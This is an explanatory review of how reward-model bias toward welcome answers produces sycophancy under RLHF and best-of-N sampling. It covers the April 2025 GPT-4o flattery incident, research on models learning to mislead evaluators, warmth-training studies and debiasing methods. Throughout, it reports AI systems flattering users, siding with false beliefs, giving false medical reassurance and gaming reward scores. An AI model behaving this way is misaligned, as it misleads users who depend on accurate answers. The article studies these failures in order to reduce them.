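The effect of a reward model's bias on the policy depends mainly on whether the bias makes a false answer score higher than the true one. If the false answer scores one point higher, training can turn a model that usually gives the true answer into one that rarely does. Training makes the true answer more common as long as it still scores higher, even by a reduced margin.

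### From a lead in score to a change in behaviour

In RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of a language model that can already answer questions, called the base model here. Developers then train the policy to maximise

average score − β × (KL divergence from the base model).

The KL divergence is zero if the policy gives every answer the same probability as the base model does, and it grows as the two drift apart. The number β sets how heavily training penalises that drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same standard solution to this problem as Christian and colleagues did for implicit rewards. With β dividing the score instead of multiplying it, the solution is

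P(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here P(y | x) is the trained policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and P_base(y | x) is the base model's. The score is r(x, y), and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. A small β means strong training. Real training only approximates this solution.

With just two possible answers, one true and one false, Z(x) cancels and the formula becomes

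odds of the truth after training = odds before × exp(lead of the true answer / β).

Suppose the base model reports a malignant result correctly 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the reward model scores a false reassurance 1.0 higher than the correct report. With β = 0.5, training divides those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model reports the result correctly 55% of the time. With β = 0.25, training divides the odds by about 55, and the model is correct 14% of the time.

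The other rows of this table use the invented reward model from the crossed test. That model had a valence effect of 0.8 but still scored the true answer higher after both reports.

| Case | Lead of the true answer | Truth before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False good news scores higher | −1.0 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| Malignant report, truth scores higher | 0.6 | 90% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
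| Benign report, truth scores higher | 2.2 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training on the biased reward model in the lower rows reduces both kinds of error. With β = 0.5, false reassurances fall from 10% to 3.2%, and false alarms fall from 10% to 0.14%. The bias appears only in the remaining errors, where false reassurances are now about 24 times as common as false alarms. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see only an improvement.

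The base model's certainty also matters. If it had given the true answer 99.9% of the time, then with β = 0.5 the same one-point lead for the false answer would have lowered that rate only to 99.3%.

Best-of-N, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gap between them. If the false answer scores even slightly higher than the true one, best-of-N returns the true answer only when all N samples are true. If each sample has a 90% chance of being true, that happens 53% of the time with six samples and 19% with sixteen.

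### When training increases agreement

Real prompts have many possible true and false answers, and their scores vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. The exponential gives a lot of weight to rare answers with very high scores.

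For example, suppose every true answer scores 1, while 99% of false answers score 0 and the other 1% are so persuasive that they score 4. The average false answer scores only 0.04. If 90% of the model's answers are true before training, training with β = 1 raises that share to 94%. Stronger training lowers it, to 68% with β = 0.5 and to less than 1% with β = 0.25. A reward model can therefore look safe under mild training but make answers much less accurate under stronger training.

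Weak training shifts a model toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average score lead of agreeing answers over correcting ones equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training would make corrections more common.

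Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 replies endorsing the user's mistake and 64 staying factual. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

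They then ran best-of-N on ordinary replies. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The scores that predicted this came from a different model's replies, so the test wasn't circular. This result helps explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, and why best-of-N reduced some kinds of sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

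A model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than before this training, even though corrective answers scored higher on most prompts. Perhaps the model's answers shifted more on the remaining prompts, or perhaps PPO found high-scoring agreeable answers that were not apparent from the average scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

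On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

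A change in weighting alone can cause this. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1.0 above an agreeable reply, and the user ratings score the agreeable reply 2.0 above the correction. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the user ratings have a weight of 0.1, the correction leads by 0.7. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favor it.

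User ratings may also be more biased than those of hired raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that labels favour agreement more when people judge replies to their own prompts, because they are more likely to share any mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but users who give a thumbs-up in ChatGPT are rating replies to their own prompts.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing for several reasons. The update did well on its standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it based on that result. But thumbs ratings were among the measures used in such trials. A model that had learned to get a thumbs-up would do well, so the trial was a poor check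 on the new reward signal.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

These accounts are the developer's own early assessment, and they contain no figures on how much each change contributed. They are good evidence that a reward signal can make a widely used model more agreeable, but weaker evidence that it makes a model favor good news, because a model that validates doubts and reinforces negative emotions is following the user's mood even when that mood is unpleasant.

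### A score that cannot track the truth

A reward model can favour true answers only if its input contains enough information to recognise them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no more correct. In one task, the model was given a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward rose during training, but accuracy did not.

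In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the story. The policy received the story, but the code cut it so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the text needed to answer, according to GPT-4o's assessment. When they repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

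They then gave both models the missing text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run with Llama 3.1 and reasoning but without the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the original decline in accuracy also depended on other parts of the setup.

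For their critique, Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the study's settings, with little computing power, and did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators. The study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work also judged without seeing the whole story. Fluri and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this study shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

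In the crossed test, a reward model without the text needed to check an answer would have an accuracy effect of zero, so any bias toward good news would make the false reassurance score higher than the truth. With a valence effect of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the probability of the true answer would fall from 90% to 55%. This could happen if a long pathology report gave the diagnosis on a page that was missing from the reward model's input. When a score can't reflect whether an answer is true, training will favour whatever else raises the score, such as fluency, confidence or how welcome the answer is.

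### Training models to be warmer

Training can also make models less accurate without any reward model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the final version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations, with instructions to make them warmer but preserve their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

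The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Starting error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The rise reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but happiness and anger made no significant difference. Sadness may have had this effect because it calls for comfort, and comforting someone can conflict with correcting them. Matching the user's mood would not explain the result, because anger should then have mattered too.

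Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise only to 7.0 points.

The most important control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The preprint tested this on two models and the final version on three, the smallest with 32 billion parameters. Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. But the directness of the cold style might itself improve accuracy and hide damage from the training.

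Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a neutral control by leaving the original replies unchanged. They trained three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. This table averages the changes in accuracy on three of the tests that both studies used, which cover trivia, common misconceptions and medicine.

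| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

On average, the models lost about 6 points with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause was how different the conversations were from the test questions, not warmth. When they trained the models on 4,803 warm answers to questions more like those in the tests, the average loss on the same three tests was only about half a point.

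The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The small Llama model's result on the knowledge test hints that small models may lose accuracy after almost any such training. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and Shi and colleagues ran their neutral control only on small ones. A neutral control on a large model would show whether training for warmth lowers accuracy there more than neutral training does.

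Shi and colleagues' results don't fully rule out harm from warmth either. After training on warm answers to test-like questions, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, though that experiment had no neutral control. Their sycophancy test couldn't settle the question because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time, leaving little room for an increase.

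Only one of the experiments trained a model on a reward for empathy, which is closer to the concern about reward models. The reward also included terms for length and quality. Qwen2.5-7B became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. The result is only suggestive because it comes from a single run on one model.

### How current models handle unwelcome answers

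Several studies from 2026 tested models on questions where the honest answer is often unwelcome. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 53 questions about survival, recurrence and treatment. Five health professionals rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one.

| Chatbot | Safe answers | Median accuracy (1 to 5) | Median empathy (1 to 5) |
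|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 90.6% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79.2% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Copilot | 77.4% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Doubao | 69.8% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 62.3% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Only the difference in safety between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini scored highest on both accuracy and empathy, so these products show no obvious conflict between the two.

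The safety ratings can't show whether the chatbots were too hopeful, because an answer counted as unsafe if it played down the need for medical care, but also if it caused excessive fear or predicted a definite survival time. A better test would be to give the chatbots the cancer's stage and treatment, ask them for the typical survival time, and compare their answers with published statistics. If most of the wrong answers were overestimates, that would indicate a bias towards good news.

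*ContextAdapt* (2026) includes scenarios that come closer to this. In one, a patient asks whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job, and the evidence is considerably worse than they seem to hope. In another, a client overestimates their chances at trial. The expected response to both is a direct, candid answer. Adding versions in which the truth is better than the person fears would make these scenarios a kind of crossed test.

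Patients can also talk a model out of a correct diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), a simulated patient stated a false belief about their illness over three turns. MedGemma-27B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, lost 17.1 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were the least sycophantic. Models often switched to a diagnosis that neither they nor the patient had suggested, and agreement with the patient can't explain those switches. The models may have treated the patient's objection as a sign that their first answer was wrong, without accepting the patient's alternative.

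*Sycophantic Praise* measured how much the praise in a reply exceeded what the user's work deserved. It estimated deserved praise from the work's quality and the user's expected ability, so the same compliment could suit a child who solved a sum but not an engineer who solved the same one. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

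The rates varied far more by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of contributions in chemistry and 1.3% in economics, but 41.9% in moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9%. One explanation is that raters and reward models can check a chemistry answer but find a moral argument harder to judge, so flattery can influence the score more. But people also disagree more about how much praise a moral argument deserves. Two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which replies were excessive.

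AI reviews of academic papers show a milder form of leniency. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), AI reviews of some weak papers identified limitations in significance and methods, as the human reviews did, but their tone was more positive and they didn't give low scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that language models rarely criticised the quality of the writing, although human reviewers regularly did. However, some models criticised missing code or data more often than human reviewers did.

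The high scores could come from a reluctance to give bad news, but the models may also have accepted the authors' claims about their own work, which authors usually present as important and successful. Removing the claims about importance before the review would help to separate these explanations. If the scores stayed high, the second explanation would be less likely.

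## Attempts to correct the score

A developer who finds that a reward model favours the wrong answers can retrain it on different data, edit the trained model, or change how the reward is calculated. Researchers have tried all three against sycophancy, emotional wording, length and other features of style. Nobody appears to have tested them on content valence, so it is unknown whether they would stop a reward model from marking down true reports of bad news.

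### Adding biased answers that lose

A reward model can learn to ignore a feature from examples in which the response with that feature is rejected. To create such examples, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o generate extra rejected responses, each with a feature from their benchmark, such as emotional wording, flattery or a confident manner. In one example, the user asks for 2 plus 2 "but spooky", and the added response confidently answers 666. Two PhD students checked 100 of the training examples, found the intended feature in 87, and agreed that the preferred response was still better in 96.

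Zhou and colleagues also replaced the usual comparison of two responses with a contrastive loss. If the preferred response scores r(c) and the rejected responses score r(1), r(2) and so on, the standard form is

loss = −log [exp(r(c)) / (exp(r(c)) + exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + …)].

With only one rejected response, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. With more, the preferred response has to outscore both the ordinary rejected response and the biased one.

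The table shows the results for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. In the altered pairs, the worse response has the biasing feature. The last column is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the alteration.

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Bias Sensitivity Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, ordinary data | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Pairwise loss, extra biased responses | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
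| Contrastive loss, ordinary data | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Contrastive loss, extra biased responses | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

The extra data made far more difference than the new loss. Targeting specific biases also mattered. OffsetBias, an older dataset built around more general errors, reduced the rate only to 29.6%. Training against flattery and emotional wording may therefore do little about content valence unless the training examples cover that too. These rates combine nine biases, and sentiment is only one of them.

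The method lowered agreement with the labels of JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, from 60.9% to 58.3%, and by 4 points for a similar model built on Llama. The extra data may not have caused the drop, since agreement rose to 63.1% when Zhou and colleagues used the same data with the pairwise loss.

More worryingly, the final model did better on the altered pairs than on the originals. An unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. The model may have learned to penalize the features, so that adding one to the worse response makes the choice easier, or the benchmark's filtering may have left easier pairs. Adding the features to the better response instead would show which explanation is right.

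The same method could target content valence by adding false reassurances as rejected responses, but the mix of examples would matter. Take the invented reward model from the crossed test, with an accuracy effect of 1.4 and a valence effect of 0.8. If every added example has a malignant report and a rejected "It isn't cancer," training raises the true answer's lead only for malignant reports. It could raise that lead from 0.6 to 3.0 by moving the valence effect to −1.6, without improving the accuracy effect. After a benign report, the true answer's lead would then be 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, so "It's cancer" would outscore the truth. Adding an equal number of benign reports with a rejected false alarm would discourage this, because the reward model could no longer lower its loss just by penalising good news.

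### Making the score independent of a feature

Developers can also leave the data alone and penalise the reward model during training whenever its scores depend on an irrelevant feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call the result a causal reward model. Ideally, a response would get the same score if only the irrelevant feature changed, but that is hard to train for directly, because few datasets contain the same response with and without the feature. Wang and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the scores should be statistically independent of the feature. They sort responses into groups, such as short and long ones, and train with

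loss = preference loss + λ × (distance between the groups' score distributions),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the distributions are identical.

To test their method on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues planted a bias. In each prompt, the user suggested the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. The preferred response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected one did in the other 20%. A reward model that learned only from this phrase would add log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points, to the score of any response that began with it. They report that their method reduced the planted bias, as well as biases involving length, shortcuts and demographic groups. However, the user's suggestion was right in every prompt, so the experiment tested whether the method reduces the reward for a stock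 phrase, not for agreeing with a false belief.

Independence would be a poor goal for content valence if the truth is usually pleasant. Suppose reports are benign in 80% of prompts, and the reward model scores both "It's cancer" and "It isn't cancer" after every report. The good-news answer is then true 80% of the time and the bad-news answer 20% of the time. If a true answer earns a points and good news earns v points, the good-news answers score higher on average by

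(0.8a + v) − 0.2a = 0.6a + v.

A strong penalty would bring this to zero, which requires v = −0.6a. With a = 1.4, the valence effect would be −0.84, so the reward model would favour bad news.

Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. This would work better here if the labels are accurate, because the preferred answers would all be true and the rejected ones all false. Good news would then no longer score higher just for being true more often. But if raters sometimes prefer false reassurance, some preferred answers will be false and the problem will partly return.

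### Removing a direction

A third approach edits a finished reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, the researchers used contrasting examples, such as plain answers and hedged ones, to find a direction p, of length one, in the activations that enter the final layer of each of five reward models. They then removed some or all of each answer's activation along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes all of it.

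The removal worked well for hedging. Before it, the five reward models' accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Afterward, hedging changed their accuracy by less than 4 points. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

It worked much less well for agreement with the user. This table gives simple averages over the four question sets described earlier.

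| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion, before → after | Accepts a right correction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |

All five models lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on school maths, which agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the removal (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and with right corrections far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Less agreement should have lowered both rates, so the removal probably also damaged the model's ability to judge the answers.

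A further test helps explain the failure. The researchers trained classifiers on the same activations to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar classifiers for hedging scored between 0.81 and 1.00. If the activations barely distinguish harmful agreement from useful agreement, no single direction can be used to remove one and keep the other.

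Removing a good-news direction would have a similar drawback if it overlaps with the truth direction. In the earlier example, the two directions were 50 degrees apart and the final layer's weights pointed along the truth direction. Removing the good-news direction would eliminate the valence effect, but also reduce the accuracy effect by cos²(50°), or about 41%. After a malignant report, the true answer would still score higher than the false one, but by a smaller margin than it had after a benign report before the change. Retraining the final layer on balanced examples might restore some of the accuracy effect.

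### Replacing neurons' values

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited individual neurons while the reward model was scoring. They first looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. They then replaced each of these neurons' activity with its median over 500 sample pairs. This affected less than 2% of the neurons in each of two reward models.

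In one example, a long, neatly formatted answer wrongly attributed autumn leaf colours to a special hormone. The reward model FsfairX scored it −3.03, just above a short, correct answer at −3.05. With the edit, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.06 against −3.13 for the wrong one.

Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.8% for FsfairX and from 89.0% to 89.1% for the other model. On pairs where the preferred response had fewer exclamation marks, the feature closest to tone, FsfairX improved from 71.1% to 72.2% and the other model did not improve. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 97 such pairs, which would make FsfairX's improvement one more correctly ranked pair. The experiment did not test agreement or content valence.

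The edited scores were more useful for choosing training data. Shinoda and colleagues used them to label preference pairs, then trained Llama 3 8B on those pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with one reward model and from 37.8% to 39.5% with the other.

This approach seems poorly suited to correcting for content valence. A reward model can ignore exclamation marks without losing factual information, but neurons that respond to good and bad news presumably also help it distinguish "malignant" from "benign". Most of the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues found were in early layers, whose output later layers depend on. Holding these neurons at their medians could leave the model unable to distinguish a true diagnosis from a false one.

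### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changed only the weights w of the final layer. For a feature with direction C, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

With λ = 1, this gives the same scores as removing the direction from the activations. But BiasReducer sets λ separately for each feature, choosing the value that changes scores the most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. This matters because features can carry useful information as well as bias. On one benchmark, separate values of λ improved a reward model's accuracy by 11.8 points, compared with 8.4 points for one shared value.

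BiasReducer also selects corrections for a new dataset, using only the responses and their scores. It prioritises features that vary most closely with the scores and corrections that would change the scores the most. The features include length, formatting, confidence, hedging, emoji use and sycophancy.

BiasReducer, which combines several corrections, raised the average accuracy of five reward models on JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%. That average covers other biases besides sentiment and sycophancy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved on either of those two. Two methods that retrained the reward models raised average accuracy by less, 4.6 and 3.5 points, although one of them did better than BiasReducer on two of the five models.

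Liu and colleagues also tested more directly whether the correction helps by training two small policies with a reward model before and after the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers.

| Policy | Stage | Sycophancy | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on original scores | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on corrected scores | 0.04 | 4.53 |
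| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained on original scores | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained on corrected scores | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Training on the original scores increased sycophancy in both policies, while training on the corrected scores reduced it below the starting level with little or no loss of quality. Sycophancy ratings were low throughout, so the absolute changes are small, and the results come from only one reward model.

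Selecting corrections without labels would be risky for content valence. If most true answers in a dataset are good news, even a reward model that scores only accuracy will give good news higher scores on average. BiasReducer could treat this difference as a bias and remove it. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but only if the held-out pairs include enough cases where the true answer is bad news.

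### Scoring with a weighted rubric

A developer can also break the score into parts that people can read. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. Language models scored responses on the 89 criteria most relevant to the experiments, and the reward was

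reward = sum of (weight × score on each criterion).

Gaebler and colleagues estimated the starting weights by having three open models rank responses according to the constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma 3 12B's rankings favoured the more sycophantic response when the other criteria were equal, so its weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A preference like Gemma's would be much harder to notice in an ordinary reward model.

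To detect sycophancy, the grader compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed. Agreement alone didn't count, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the opinion.

Gaebler and colleagues then made the weight on sycophancy increasingly negative. At each setting, they selected the highest-scoring response to every prompt and trained the three models on those responses. They then asked the trained models to rate, on a five-point scale, a text that the user claimed to like or dislike. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially as the penalty grew, both for poems and maths solutions, which were in the training data, and for arguments, which were not. Some difference remained even with a large penalty, partly because a sycophantic response can still be selected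 if the grader fails to recognise it as sycophantic.

This tests agreement, but a rubric could limit a preference for good news in another way. In a separate experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with rubric-based ones picked up little. The rubric recorded whether a response treated people differently by gender, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favour stereotypes.

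A rubric with no criterion for good news could not reward it directly. A preference for good news could still affect the score through related criteria, such as how comforting a response is. The grader could also rate claims as more accurate when they are good news, much as the morality of an act influenced grammar ratings in the study by Cho and colleagues. Running the crossed test on the accuracy criterion alone would show whether this happens.

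### Separate scores and reference answers

A simpler version of the rubric uses two scores, one for correctness and one for manner. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier example, ODIN, which has two final layers, one for length and one for the quality of the content. Developers use only the quality score when they train the policy. A reward for medical answers would need to keep both scores, because manner matters too, but it could limit the weight given to manner. If manner earns between 0 and 1 point and correctness earns 2, any true answer will score higher than any false one, however tactful the false one is.

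This guarantee holds only if the correctness score is right. A reference answer can make the score more reliable. For the blood test, the developer would record that 8.2% is in the diabetic range and reward the policy for reaching that conclusion. Developers already use similar checks for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code. In the crossed test, a perfect check worth 1 point gives the true answer a lead of 1 after either report, so the accuracy effect is 1 and the valence effect is 0.

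A reference check can also compensate for a biased reward model. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, a 1-point lead for the false reassurance cut the policy's rate of true answers from 90% to 55%. If the check adds 2 points for a correct answer, the true answer leads by 1 point, and training raises the rate from 90% to 98.5%.

Many questions have no reference answer, such as whether a patient will recover or whether a friend was wrong to leave. Even when there is a reference, a language model usually has to decide whether a free-form answer matches it, and that model could count a vague or hopeful answer as a match. It would be useful to test the grader on answers that vary independently in accuracy and desirability before anyone trains on its scores.

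A reward model can also learn other preferences from labels of truth. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on datasets about truthfulness. The models still tended to give left-leaning political statements higher scores than right-leaning ones. This might reflect which facts the datasets covered, associations in the underlying language models, or a real overlap between political views and factual claims. Similarly, a reward model trained on true statements that are mostly pleasant might learn to favour pleasant statements, even if every label is correct.

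### Correcting too much

Attempts to remove a bias can produce the opposite one, as happened with length in some newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct answer 81% of the time at normal length, but only 56% of the time when that answer was longer. Removing the length direction raised its accuracy on the longer answers to 76%.

A correction strength that helps one reward model can harm another. The same researchers tested whether reward models preferred a high-confidence label on questions they could answer and a low-confidence label on questions they couldn't. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing half of the confidence direction left the correlation between the preferred label and correctness at 0.35, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.13. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

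If a developer penalises cheerful wording because it sometimes accompanies false reassurance, a curt answer can outscore a kind one that is equally correct. The penalty may also be unnecessary, since the recent judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already marked cheerful wording down. The rubric by Gaebler and colleagues scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate faults, which reduces the risk that a developer who penalises empty praise will also reward cruelty.

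Removing all sensitivity to good and bad news would also make tact impossible to reward. "Great news" suits a result of 5.4% and is a terrible way to announce one of 8.2%, so a reward model has to recognise bad news to judge the tone. A better target is a score that uses content valence only for this purpose. Let tone be +1 if cheerful, 0 if neutral and −1 if regretful, and let news be +1 if good and −1 if bad. Then one possible score is

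score = a × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + m × tone × news.

The second term is positive when the tone suits the news and negative when it doesn't. Good news in neutral wording gets no extra points. With a = 1.4 and m = 0.3, a gentle and correct report of the 8.2% result scores 1.7, a cheerful but correct one scores 1.1, and a cheerful false reassurance scores 0.3. A correct report always scores higher than a false one as long as a is more than twice m.
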